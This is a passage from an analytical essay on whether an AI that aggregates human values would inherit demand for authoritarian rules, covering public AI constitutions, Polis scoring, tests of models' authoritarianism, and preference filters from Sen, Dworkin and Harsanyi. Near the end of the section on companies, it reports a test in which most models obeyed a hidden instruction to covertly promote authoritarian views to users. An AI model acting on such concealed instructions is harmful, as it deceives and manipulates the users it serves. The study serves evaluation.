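Stenner's belief that people can't shed the predisposition relies partly on genetics. In her HOPE not hate essay, she puts its heritability at about 50 percent. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) gives a range of 30 to 50 percent from earlier studies of the RWA scale, with another 10 to 30 percent from surroundings that twins share. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* estimates 32 percent for genes, 30 percent for shared surroundings and 37 percent for individual experience.

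These figures come from comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. In one earlier German study, RWA scores correlated at 0.88 between identical twins and 0.60 between fraternal twins, after correction for measurement error. The simplest calculation doubles the difference to get the genetic share and takes the rest of the identical twins' similarity as the effect of shared surroundings:

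- genes: 2 × (0.88 − 0.60) = 0.56
- shared surroundings: 0.88 − 0.56 = 0.32
- everything else: 1 − 0.88 = 0.12

The parents' scores correlated at 0.45, but the calculation assumes that parents pair off at random. This makes fraternal twins more genetically alike than the calculation allows for, so it understates the role of genes.

But heritability measures how much of the variation among people under existing conditions comes from genetic differences, not how much people would change under new conditions. Height is highly heritable, yet average height rose in many countries during the twentieth century as diets improved. Americans' scores on PRRI's scale also fell between 2024 and 2025, too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. A heritability of 50 percent therefore doesn't mean that half of the code's supporters would keep their view after reflection.

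Kandler and colleagues also found signs that authoritarianism remains open to influence. They studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27, and expected genetic differences to matter more in the older groups as young people began choosing their own surroundings. The genetic share didn't grow significantly, but the effect of experiences that twins shared with each other and not with their other siblings grew from insignificant at 15 to significant in adulthood. Parents also passed authoritarianism on to their children by non-genetic means. Stenner could reply that the study's short RWA questionnaire measured the attitudes people express and missed the underlying predisposition. Even if she is right, a value-aggregating AI would still collect those attitudes.

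### Reflecting in company

Stenner's most direct challenge to CEV is her claim, in the HOPE not hate essay, that society pushes authoritarian people "to their intolerant extremes" when it forces them to live with more diversity than they can handle. If so, a simulated humanity that grew up together in one huge, varied, argumentative society might want more enforcement than present humanity does.

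She thinks some contact backfires, but that well-funded programs that help immigrants learn the language and get to know their neighbors could raise trust for a long time. She also calls authoritarian people "remarkably malleable" and expects many of them to accept a diverse society that looks and feels united. Under her theory, CEV could therefore reduce or increase support for the code, depending on the kind of social contact the AI simulates.

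Organized discussions show a similar range. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, then survey them again after they have read balanced briefing papers, talked in moderated small groups, and questioned experts. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues did this with about 500 American voters over a long weekend. Support among Republican participants for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there legally fell by about half.

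People who discuss politics only with those who already agree with them tend instead to become more extreme. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from liberal Boulder, Colorado, and separate groups from conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterward, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.

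The two studies suggest that a mix of views, good information and a moderator matter more than discussion itself. Neither measured the wish to enforce conformity, and one weekend can't show whether people keep their new opinions. An AI that modeled people as participants in a well-run deliberative poll would probably find less demand for the common code than one that modeled them as talking mostly to their own side, as many do now. Someone would have to choose between those models, because the phrase "grown up farther together" doesn't specify which is right.

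### How many would have to change their minds

The optimistic argument is about supporters who would drop the code, but some opponents might also take it up. If s is present support, a is the share of supporters who would leave and b is the share of opponents who would join, support after reflection is

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

In calm times, the common code has 43 supporters and 57 opponents. If 30 percent of supporters and 10 percent of opponents switch sides, support falls to about 36 percent. If 10 percent of supporters and 25 percent of opponents switch, it rises to about 53 percent.

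| Supporters who drop the code | No opponents join | 10% of opponents join | 25% of opponents join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 44% | 53% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| 50% | 22% | 27% | 36% |

Opponents outnumber supporters by about 1.3 to 1, so support falls only if the share of supporters who drop the code is more than about 1.3 times the share of opponents who adopt it. If 30 percent of supporters dropped it and 25 percent of opponents adopted it, support would still rise.

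Opponents could have good reasons to switch. Some may underestimate real dangers, and might accept controls they now reject if they learned how easily a small group could release a deadly virus. Others might conclude after long thought that a society without shared customs leaves too many people lonely. A devout supporter of the code would add that people who knew more would know God. Liberals who expect reflection to correct everyone else's errors have to accept that they may be wrong about some things too.

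The evidence on education suggests that support for the code would fall moderately. The twin-based estimate, a drop from 35 to 32 percent, is a net loss of about 9 percent of supporters, and the same proportional loss would reduce support for the code from 43 percent to about 39. If degrees caused the entire American gap, the same reasoning would give about 30 percent. None of the studies found close to a quarter of opponents changing sides, although the dictatorships' schools and the Colorado Springs groups show that learning and discussion can move people away from liberal views. The best guess is therefore that between 30 and 39 percent would still want the code, but this is fragile because CEV would change people much more than any university does.

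The exact number matters only if the coherence rules stop applying. Under those rules, neither 36 nor 53 percent support would be enough to impose the code against strong opposition, but 53 percent would pass it in a simple vote among extrapolated people. Making the coherence requirement permanent would therefore do more to keep a code like this from passing than any change reflection is likely to make in its supporters' views.

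## What public consultations and trained models show

Nobody has yet given a value-aggregating AI authority over a country's rules. But AI companies have asked the public how a chatbot should behave, and researchers have tested trained models for authoritarian leanings. The rules from these consultations restrict other people very little, and models rarely promote authoritarian views in ordinary use. Both results look less authoritarian than the surveys of voters would suggest, partly because of choices the companies made.

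### The public constitution of 2023

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sample was representative by age, gender, income and region. It included only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had attracted many off-topic submissions.

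Participants used Polis, an online tool for discussions among large groups. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The organizers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

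Most of the 75 principles in the final constitution concern honesty, balance, kindness and clear language. Several express a wish for order, though they mainly restrict the chatbot itself. It should be as law-abiding as possible, always show good manners and avoid promoting extreme beliefs. Others favor individual freedom. The chatbot should respect human autonomy, avoid judging its users, encourage acceptance of people of every religion and sexual orientation, and never try to rule or lead humans.

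Principles that are harmless in a polite, law-abiding chatbot could do harm in an AI that wrote public rules. In a country that punishes people for leaving their religion, a law-abiding AI would help enforce the punishment. Someone would also have to decide which beliefs were extreme.

Some participants did want to control other people, but moderators removed at least two of their proposals regardless of how popular they might have been. One was that "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record". Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists this removal among the organizers' subjective judgment calls and accepts that reasonable people could disagree with it. The other was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the moderators removed because the chatbot had no way to report anything. Their reasons made sense for a chatbot in 2023. But an AI with authority over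 public life could do both, and the final list doesn't show how many people would have wanted it to.

### How Polis scores a proposal

The organizers selected statements by their group-aware consensus, a score meant to prevent a majority from overriding everyone else. Polis first sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike. It then estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. With two groups, the formula is

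score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Polis found two groups among the 1,002 participants. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. A pass lowers the score because it doesn't count as agreement.

Suppose the hundred people deciding on the common code of dress, worship and speech use Polis after the scare, when 56 of them support the code. Polis might sort them into a group of 60 who nearly all support it and a group of 40 who nearly all oppose it.

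| Proposal | Group A (60 people) | Group B (40 people) | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the common code | 90% agree | 5% agree | 56% agree | 0.045 |
| Leave people free to differ | 10% agree | 95% agree | 44% agree | 0.095 |
| Tell the truth | 95% agree | 90% agree | 93% agree | 0.855 |

A majority supports the code, but it fails because group B rejects it. Even if everyone in group A came to support the code, its score would rise only to 0.05. Leaving people free to differ also fails, so the constitution would contain no rule on the question. The AI would still have to respond when the question came up, and would probably follow its designers' defaults.

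In 2023 the organizers also dropped two of their own example statements because neither won enough support across both groups. One put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty and personal responsibility ahead of collective welfare.

The score can also exclude liberal protections. The organizers' examples included statements that the AI should support democracy and that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful, but neither idea appears in the final constitution. Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which drew on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, named freedom of thought, expression, assembly and religion. The public's version mentions only a general right to freedom, alongside equality and fair treatment.

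A minority can block a proposal only if it is large enough within a group or forms a group of its own. With two groups, a statement passes if slightly more than 85 percent of each agree. If the people a rule would punish made up 14 percent of each group and everyone else supported it, the rule would score 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and enter the constitution. If Polis recognized the same people as a separate group, the rule would score close to zero. The protection therefore depends on how Polis groups people, which is by their votes on every topic. A small sect might vote like its neighbors on everything except its own rites, so Polis might not recognize it as a separate group.

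The organizers chose the 0.723 cutoff to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, not for any democratic reason. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95. They thought training was more likely to succeed if the two documents were similar in length. A longer public constitution would have required a lower cutoff and let in more divisive statements.

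Few statements divided people as sharply as the common code would. For the median statement, the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed was 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues conclude that people mostly agreed about how chatbots should behave. This agreement may not extend to questions of public order, because it is easier to agree on a chatbot's manners than on who may hold a demonstration.

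Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The models did equally well at language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. When asked whether cutting in line at a grocery store should carry the death penalty, the public's model called the idea "hugely disproportionate and barbaric". The other model declined to discuss harming people. On this question, which few people would find difficult, consulting the public had not made the model harsher.

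### What people asked of OpenAI

OpenAI ran a broader exercise in 2025 to test its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person read up to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time.

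Some of that agreement may come from the method. The model that applied the Spec had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have interpreted vague rules in ways people tend to like. OpenAI also chose the requests and had models write the answers, so participants could rank only the answers they were given.

The disagreements mostly concerned speech, including political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. If many participants had wanted tighter control over what others may say, these disagreements should have shown it. In the two best-documented disputes, participants instead favored looser rules. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports substantial support for letting the model write political content tailored to particular audiences, and participants also favored allowing erotica for consenting adults.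 OpenAI rejected the first change, fearing large-scale political targeting, and postponed the second.

In both cases the company was more restrictive than the people it consulted. That counts against the simple prediction that consulting the public would produce an authoritarian AI. But the participants were judging a chatbot's answers to individual users, and someone can want a permissive chatbot for herself and still want the police to break up a demonstration. OpenAI adds that people judged each case in isolation, without weighing wider effects such as large-scale political manipulation.

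A follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined the reasons behind the rankings. It published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 requests. Participants rated criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to +10 (the answer should do this) and could add their own. One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. On average, participants opposed helping him, even within the law.

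Because these ratings record how strongly people feel, they provide information that simple comparisons of answers leave out. They also give determined individuals more influence. Hitzig and colleagues weight each criterion in the full dataset as follows:

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 3, its weight is 3 × 2 = 6. A participant who writes her own criterion is the only person who rates it, so a rating of 10 gives it a weight of 10 × 1 = 10. On that request, she outweighs 16 people with a milder preference. Hitzig and colleagues present this formula as one option among several, but an AI that used it for public rules would give zealots extra weight.

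They also made a shorter version that keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each request. They acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. In one example, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four criteria is that the answer should avoid personal opinions, and another is that it should affirm same-sex relationships as morally equal to heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs could reasonably feel that the second of these overrides her family's views. Nobody would punish her for those views, so the pressure is far milder than under the common code. Still, the example shows that a consultation can pass on a liberal majority's wish to correct other people as well as a conservative one's.

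When 982 people later ranked new answers to 140 of the requests, individuals' rankings agreed with the criteria's scores a little over 60 percent of the time. The crowd's average ranking agreed with the scores on about three-quarters of the comparisons. An AI that followed the criteria would therefore be fairly good at pleasing the group but would often disappoint individuals.

### What models say on questionnaires and in use

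In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States on 15 psychologists' questionnaires about authoritarianism and related beliefs. The models first chose from fixed options, then responded to the same statements in their own words. They also chose what to do in 120 invented situations and responded to 1,000 realistic requests for writing on political issues, such as a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics.

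Einwiller and colleagues calculated how often each model gave the authoritarian answer on each test, either by agreeing with an authoritarian statement or by disagreeing with an anti-authoritarian one. In free-form answers to the questionnaires, the rate ranged from about 15 percent to 79 percent, with Russia's GigaChat the highest. On the realistic requests, it was about 1 to 8 percent.

The questionnaire figures are very uncertain because other AI models judged the free-form answers. Three judges had to agree before an answer counted as authoritarian. When Einwiller and colleagues checked them against human judgments, the judges caught 38 percent of authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the others. The researchers corrected for these errors with the formula

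true rate = (flagged rate − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03)

If the judges flagged 10 percent of a model's answers, the corrected rate would be 0.07 / 0.35 = 20 percent. Small errors in the checks therefore cause large errors in the result, and GigaChat's true rate could be anywhere from 52 to 100 percent.

An authoritarian answer on a questionnaire also doesn't always show a wish to control people. Two of the 15 questionnaires measure belief in a dangerous world, which may lead to authoritarianism but isn't the same thing. On the questionnaires that separate Altemeyer's three components, models often endorsed convention, but in free-form answers they rarely endorsed aggression against people who break the rules. They chose aggressive actions more often in the invented situations, perhaps because safety training hadn't covered such cases, as Einwiller and colleagues suggest.

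The realistic requests are the best guide to what users see. Looking only at riskier requests made no consistent difference to the low rates, which suggests they weren't low simply because most requests gave the models little opportunity to express authoritarian views. Even a low rate matters for people who often ask about politics. At 2 percent, someone who asks 50 political questions has about a 64 percent chance of receiving at least one authoritarian answer, assuming the answers are independent.

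Answers to multiple-choice questionnaires did not predict which models would do worse on realistic requests (the correlation across 14 models was 0.01), so a designer who relied on them alone would learn almost nothing about how an AI would behave. Free-form answers were better predictors, with a correlation of 0.65, as were responses to invented situations, at 0.56, although with so few models either figure could be far off.

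A model's country of origin didn't predict its results either. GigaChat, the American model Grok 4.1 and the European model EuroLLM all gave more authoritarian answers than most models. Earlier research cited by Einwiller and colleagues found more authoritarian opinions in models from authoritarian countries, so the question remains open.

### Half the human score

In *AuAu*, every model gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers on questionnaires, but an earlier study found that models are much less authoritarian than people. *The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025) describes a test of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok by researchers at the University of Edinburgh. The models rated 22 statements on right-wing authoritarianism and 39 on left-wing authoritarianism from 1 to 7. Under neutral instructions, their right-wing authoritarianism scores were about half those of typical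 people.

The two findings are compatible because they use different reference points. Einwiller and colleagues compare models with zero, on the view that a non-authoritarian respondent would reject every authoritarian statement. The Edinburgh researchers compared models with human averages. Suppose a questionnaire has ten authoritarian statements. A model strongly disagrees with eight of them, scoring 1 each time, and slightly agrees with two, scoring 5 each time:

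- share of authoritarian answers: 2 / 10 = 20%
- average score: (8 × 1 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 1.8

If people average 3.6 on the same questionnaire, the model scores half the human average but still gives an authoritarian answer one time in five. The tests also covered different models, so the figures may not match exactly even after accounting for the reference point.

"Half" is misleading because even someone who rejects everything scores 1, the scale's minimum. Measured from that minimum, the model in the example scores 0.8 and people score 2.6, which makes the model less than a third as authoritarian as they are.

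Zero is a reasonable but strict standard for deciding whether an AI is safe to use. Ruth, the retired nurse, would fail it because she would allow censorship of indecent magazines, yet few people would call her a danger to democracy. Comparing the AI with people is more useful for estimating how much demand it inherits. Even so, half the human score doesn't mean that aggregation passes on half the demand, because nobody trained these models to represent the population.

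The models' scores changed dramatically when the researchers told them to answer as particular kinds of people. When answering as an extremely conservative American, the models exaggerated right-wing authoritarianism to levels that Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos call unrealistic, and they underestimated the left-wing kind. A system that estimates people's wishes by simulating them might therefore attribute demands to conservatives that few real conservatives make, and so inherit more authoritarianism than the population contains.

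### Whether the leaning comes from text or feedback

A chatbot's leanings could come from the text it first learns to predict or from the later training that turns it into an assistant. Companies rarely release versions from before and after each stage, but the developers of Olmo, an open model, do. Einwiller and colleagues compared four versions of Olmo 3. The first had learned only to predict text. The other three came from successive stages of later training, in which the model learns from example answers, then from comparisons between answers, and finally from rewards for answers that a computer can check.

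On realistic requests, the earliest version had a somewhat higher rate of authoritarian responses than the later versions, but its rate was already low and similar to that of other companies' finished chatbots. We would expect a much larger gap if the training text were full of authoritarian demand and feedback removed it. The later versions all had about the same rate, so learning from comparisons made no visible difference. On questionnaires with fixed options, however, all three later versions gave more authoritarian answers than the earliest one.

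These results give little support to the idea that only human feedback keeps models from promoting authoritarian views. They also don't show that feedback makes models authoritarian, because the increase appears in the kind of test that failed to predict behavior. A model trained only to continue text may not treat a questionnaire as being about its own opinions, so its answers are hard to compare with an assistant's. Einwiller and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful assistants makes them more submissive, and submission was the part of authoritarianism that appeared most often in realistic tasks. They warn against generalizing from one family of models.

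The role-playing results suggest that models learn what authoritarian demand looks like, or at least a caricature of it, regardless of their default answers. If so, later training and instructions may mostly affect when that demand appears in their answers.

### Why today's models are poor stand-ins for the public

A finished chatbot reflects a selected group of raters and a company's rules as well as the public's values. In the method Anthropic used for both of its 2023 models, an AI model decides which of two answers better fits a written principle, so whoever writes the principles has a lot of influence. The people Anthropic hired to judge the results all lived in the United States. In opinion tests, both models were slightly closer to liberal Americans than to conservative ones, even though one followed a constitution from a sample of people chosen to represent the country.

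Developers also discard some of the most relevant evidence. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often leave examples on which raters disagree out of training datasets because they treat the disagreement as noise. A question about enforcing religious dress would divide raters sharply, so it might be left out, and the model would then learn its answer from less divisive questions or from a company rule.

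This filtering can work against people who value unity and shared custom. Bao and colleagues describe research finding that ChatGPT has a mixture of cultural values that matches no real population. ChatGPT can favor individual autonomy over collectivist norms, for example when someone must choose between family duties and a career. A person who would put her family first has a fair complaint if the AI treats her view as a mistake, which has nothing to do with wanting to punish anyone.

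In the Edinburgh study, repeated runs of a model also gave nearly identical answers, whereas human respondents differed widely. A model's low average score therefore doesn't show whether a third of the population wants dissent suppressed. Developers may also have trained the model on the questionnaires, deliberately or by accident, since many are public.

Together, these choices probably make today's models less authoritarian than a faithful combination of everyone's values would be. The Olmo results are a reason for doubt, since the version without any assistant training already produced few authoritarian answers to realistic requests. But training a model to predict text doesn't give people equal weight either, because someone who writes thousands of pages influences the model more than someone who writes none, and people who write a lot may want different things from people who don't.

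### What the companies let the public decide

Anthropic's 2023 consultation was an experiment, and at the time Claude followed a constitution that employees had compiled. Elected governments still have no formal role in Claude's constitution. Dario Amodei has raised the idea of giving them one but put it off.

OpenAI gives public opinion a limited role. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes consultations as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. But proposals from the 2025 consultation had to pass an internal review, and OpenAI was least willing to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy. It also didn't ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

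The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI announced in October 2026 gives more weight to what individual people want than to any combined public view. It says models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. Someone who wants a speech in praise of obedience can ask for one, and her request doesn't change the answers her neighbor receives. A system like this passes on very little demand to control others, as long as each person directs only her own conversations.

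That protection weakens when one organization writes the instructions for everybody. Businesses and governments that run a chatbot can give it standing instructions that users never see. Einwiller and colleagues tested a simple instruction to promote authoritarian views secretly. Under it, 15 of the 17 models agreed with authoritarian statements more often and produced far more authoritarian answers to realistic requests. The other two were Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused, and YandexGPT 5, whose answers hardly changed.

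## Safeguards that limit which preferences count

A chatbot can let each user direct only her own conversations. An AI that writes rules for everyone can't divide its work that way, but its designers could put a similar limit on the preferences it combines. They could count what people want for their own lives and ignore or restrict what those people want for everyone else's.

Excluding preferences about other people's lives would remove much of the demand for authoritarian order, because most of that demand consists of such preferences. Someone who values obedience or believes in modest dress can live that way whatever the rules are, and needs the authorities only to make other people do the same.

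The limit would not exclude all of the demand. A woman who backs surveillance after a bombing because she fears being killed wants something for herself, and so does a voter who hopes a strongman will bring prices down. The limit therefore works better on the demand that activation strengthens than on the demand that conversion adds.

### Sen's two readers

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1970), shows that protecting even a very small private sphere can conflict with giving people what they want. Sen starts from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you prefer pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would rather see them white. Sen asked only that at least two people each have the final say over one private matter. He proved that even this can violate the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one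 outcome to another, society should too. An AI that follows Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities must respect the same principle.

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) retells Sen's example of a prude and a lewd man who have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. The prude would rather suffer through the book himself than think of the other man enjoying it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. The numbers below are invented to match these rankings.

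| Outcome | Value to the prude | Value to the lewd man | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The prude reads it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The lewd man reads it | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The conflict arises in three steps:

1. If the prude isn't reading, the lewd man's reading is his own business. He wants to read, so his reading the book is better than nobody reading it.
2. If the lewd man isn't reading, the prude's reading is the prude's own business. He doesn't want to read, so nobody reading the book is better than the prude reading it.
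3. Both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it.

Every outcome is now worse than some other, so none is best. An AI that added up the values would give the book to the man who doesn't want it instead of the man who does.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights, so that the two men could agree that the prude will read the book and the lewd man won't. Sen objected that private choice would then always give way to meddling. Chang replies that it gives way only when a person cares more about someone else's reading than about his own, and that a liberal should respect that preference too. Sen also pointed out that the lewd man couldn't be sure the prude was really reading. An AI that monitored both men could solve that problem, but would also make it much harder for either to back out.

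List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, finds a version of the same conflict in Philip Pettit's republican theory, which defines freedom differently, as protection from other people's arbitrary power.

The strict paradox requires unanimity, so it would rarely arise in a whole society. The common code of dress, worship and speech would punish 15 people, who would never agree to it. The example matters more because, when the preferences were added up, each man's wish about the other outweighed his wish about himself.

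### Filtering preferences before they count

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls a rule that excludes certain preferences an "input filter" and the process of excluding them "laundering". The best-known filter comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. As Chang explains, Dworkin separates personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. A white applicant's preference for a segregated law school is personal if he favors it because it improves his chances of admission, but external if he favors it out of contempt for Black people.

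Dworkin would count only personal preferences. Otherwise, he argues, a person's chances of getting what she wants depend partly on how much other people respect her way of life, so she is no longer treated as an equal.

Harsanyi, whose formula counts every preference alike, also wanted exceptions. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that moral duties to others rest on general goodwill, which can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count. This filter is narrower than Dworkin's because it still counts preferences based on kindness or favoritism towards friends. Chang notes that Harsanyi later decided to exclude all external preferences.

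Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, derives a similar filter by asking which moral norms people would endorse if they had no moral commitments yet. He argues that they would choose norms that satisfy everyone's nonmoral goals. A devout person could object that setting aside her commitments at the start decides the question against her.

Some utilitarians think filters are unnecessary. R. M. Hare argued that real persecutors never want persecution intensely enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that numbers can make up for intensity, especially when there are few victims. For the same reason, giving hostile preferences less weight doesn't solve the problem. If each counted for a tenth of its strength, 31 people with a mild dislike of strength 1 would have a combined weight of 3.1, which would still outweigh one victim's preference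 of strength 3 if nobody else objected.

### The common code after filtering

In the illustration with a hundred people, much depends on the choice of filter. If the 43 people who support the code in calm times would follow it anyway, their preference is about other people, so Dworkin's filter removes it. The filter also removes the preferences of the 42 opponents whom the code wouldn't punish, because they are defending someone else's freedom. The preferences of the 15 targets remain, with a total strength of 45. The 13 people whom a scare converts also count if they believe the code will keep them safe, because their preference is then about their own lives.

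For Harsanyi's filter, suppose that 10 of the 35 people who score high on authoritarianism support the code out of hatred for the 15. The table gives the total preference strength for the code, then for freedom.

| Situation | No filter | Dworkin's filter | Harsanyi's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 43 to 87 | 0 to 45 | 33 to 87 |
| Activation | 78 to 87 | 0 to 45 | 58 to 87 |
| Conversion | 56 to 74 | 13 to 45 | 46 to 74 |
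| Activation and conversion together | 91 to 74 | 13 to 45 | 71 to 74 |

Both filters stop the code in the one situation where it would otherwise pass, but Harsanyi's only narrowly does so. If eight people hated the targets instead of ten, the code would win by 75 to 74 under his filter, and nobody could count the haters that accurately.

Dworkin's filter is much stronger when preferences are summed than when the majority decides. After the conversions, 13 people would vote for the code and 15 against, so three additional frightened people would be enough to pass it.

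The outcome also depends on how designers classify people's reasons. Chang would let someone's moral distaste for pornography count as a reason to restrict public displays of it, because the distaste concerns that person's own experience. A supporter of the code could likewise say that she wants to walk down the street without seeing clothes that offend her. If the designers accepted that reason from all 56 supporters after the conversions, the code would win by 56 to 45. With no filter, it would lose by 56 to 74. The filter would exclude the 29 people who were defending the 15 but still count their opponents. Those 29 could also say that they enjoy varied streets, and then the filter would change nothing.

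### Altruism and the problem of drawing the line

The loss of those 29 allies illustrates the general objection that a filter on preferences about others removes kindness and support for rights along with hostility. Dworkin accepts this because sympathy is usually unequal. A white man who takes more pleasure in other white people's success than in anyone else's can disadvantage Black people without wishing them harm. If the filter works, minorities also don't need their allies' preferences to be counted, because no hostile preferences are counted against them.

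However, Dworkin goes further than he needs to by also ignoring preferences about a person's own life if they come from moral beliefs. Chang points out that a planner who followed this rule would give no weight to the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang proposes counting moral beliefs when they guide a person's own choices and excluding them when the person wants to impose them on others.

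Even with that repair, somebody has to decide which preferences to exclude. Harsanyi admitted that he knew of no clear test for which interests are legitimate, and thought finding one would be a major step forward. The legal scholar Edwin Baker suggested excluding external preferences only when they deny people's equal worth. That would exclude racial contempt but still count much of the support for the code, because someone who wants everyone, herself included, to dress modestly isn't ranking anyone below anyone else.

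A filter based on motives would also require the AI to find out why people hold their preferences. The comparisons used to train chatbots don't record this, and people who knew that the AI discarded hostile reasons would learn to give other ones. To detect this, the AI would have to investigate citizens' private motives, which would conflict with the filter's aim of protecting a free society.

Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), hopes that people will do much of the filtering themselves. He argues that they tend to suppress selfish preferences and express ethical ones in public decisions, partly because a single vote has so little chance of changing the outcome that a voter may as well take a moral stand. As evidence, he cites research in which voters rewarded politicians for improvements in the national economy rather than in their own finances.

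This habit works against Dworkin's filter, which keeps personal wishes and removes moral ones. A citizen who sets aside her own interests and votes for public virtue may be the person who supports the common code. Goodin himself notes how effectively moral crusades win votes, and concedes that principled malevolence would survive people's own filtering.

For what remains, Goodin suggests restricting what officials may say. The British House of Commons already forbids disrespectful use of the monarch's name, and he would extend similar protection to groups of citizens, so that nobody could defend a law with racist arguments on the floor. Legislators could still vote as their constituents wished. He accepts that this would be little more than a polite fiction, but thinks it would protect people's dignity. If an AI stopped citing hostile motives but enforced the same code, the 15 would still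 be punished, even though they would no longer be insulted.

### Rights that no total can override

Designers can avoid sorting preferences by motive if they count everyone's preferences as they are and exclude some decisions from the aggregation. Dworkin thought democracies have to do this because a ballot doesn't show why someone voted as she did. Rights to free expression and to personal and sexual choice keep majorities from making the decisions that external preferences are most likely to determine.

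If dress, worship and speech are protected, the code fails in every row of the table, whether the tally is 91 to 74 or 43 to 87. Its supporters' preferences still count in full on taxes, policing and whether schools should hold a ceremony of national unity. The designers don't need to know who hates whom, and anyone can read the list of rights and argue about it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave rights this role. In his account, people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and society chooses among the remaining possibilities, "if there are any choices left to make!" A very long list of rights would leave few choices, which is a loss for people who want their community to shape its common life. With a short list, a hostile majority could still keep clinics and bus routes out of the 15 people's neighborhood without restricting how they dress or pray, and a working filter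 would prevent this.

Rights in a democracy also depend on the majority's consent, because voters can amend a constitution. Many people show little regard for particular constitutional rights, but few seriously campaign to repeal them, which Goodin finds encouraging. This supports the view that the danger is smaller than surveys suggest. An AI might keep to its list no matter how large a majority opposed it, which would strengthen the protection but also make mistakes in the list harder to correct.

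Zhi-Xuan and colleagues move further from aggregation by proposing many AI systems instead of one, each following norms that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. Negotiating would give the 15 a say that they don't have when preferences are added up. But people negotiate from unequal positions, so the process would still need a rule limiting what the stronger side can demand.

### A say over the wishes that concern you

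Thomas Cederborg's proposal protects people rather than topics. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, suggests that when a preference is about a particular person, here called Steve, the AI should take it into account only if at least one of two conditions holds:

- the preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account

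The rule would protect everyone equally. People who want to hurt others would lose their bargaining advantage, because a delegate could no longer threaten someone with a punishment that person hadn't approved.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg proposes a condition that each person must have meaningful influence over which preferences the AI adopts about her. He considers this necessary for safety but not sufficient, and argues that no AI that simply does what a group wants can meet it. In one example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, but everyone else wants the AI to change him, which it could do without side effects. An AI that carries out the group's will would change Dave, while one that meets the condition would leave him alone.

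A designer who accepts the condition can therefore no longer claim that the AI does whatever humanity wants. Cederborg thinks the designer loses nothing by giving up that claim, because a group has no will until someone chooses a rule for combining its members' wishes, and different rules produce completely different results, as they did for the common code.

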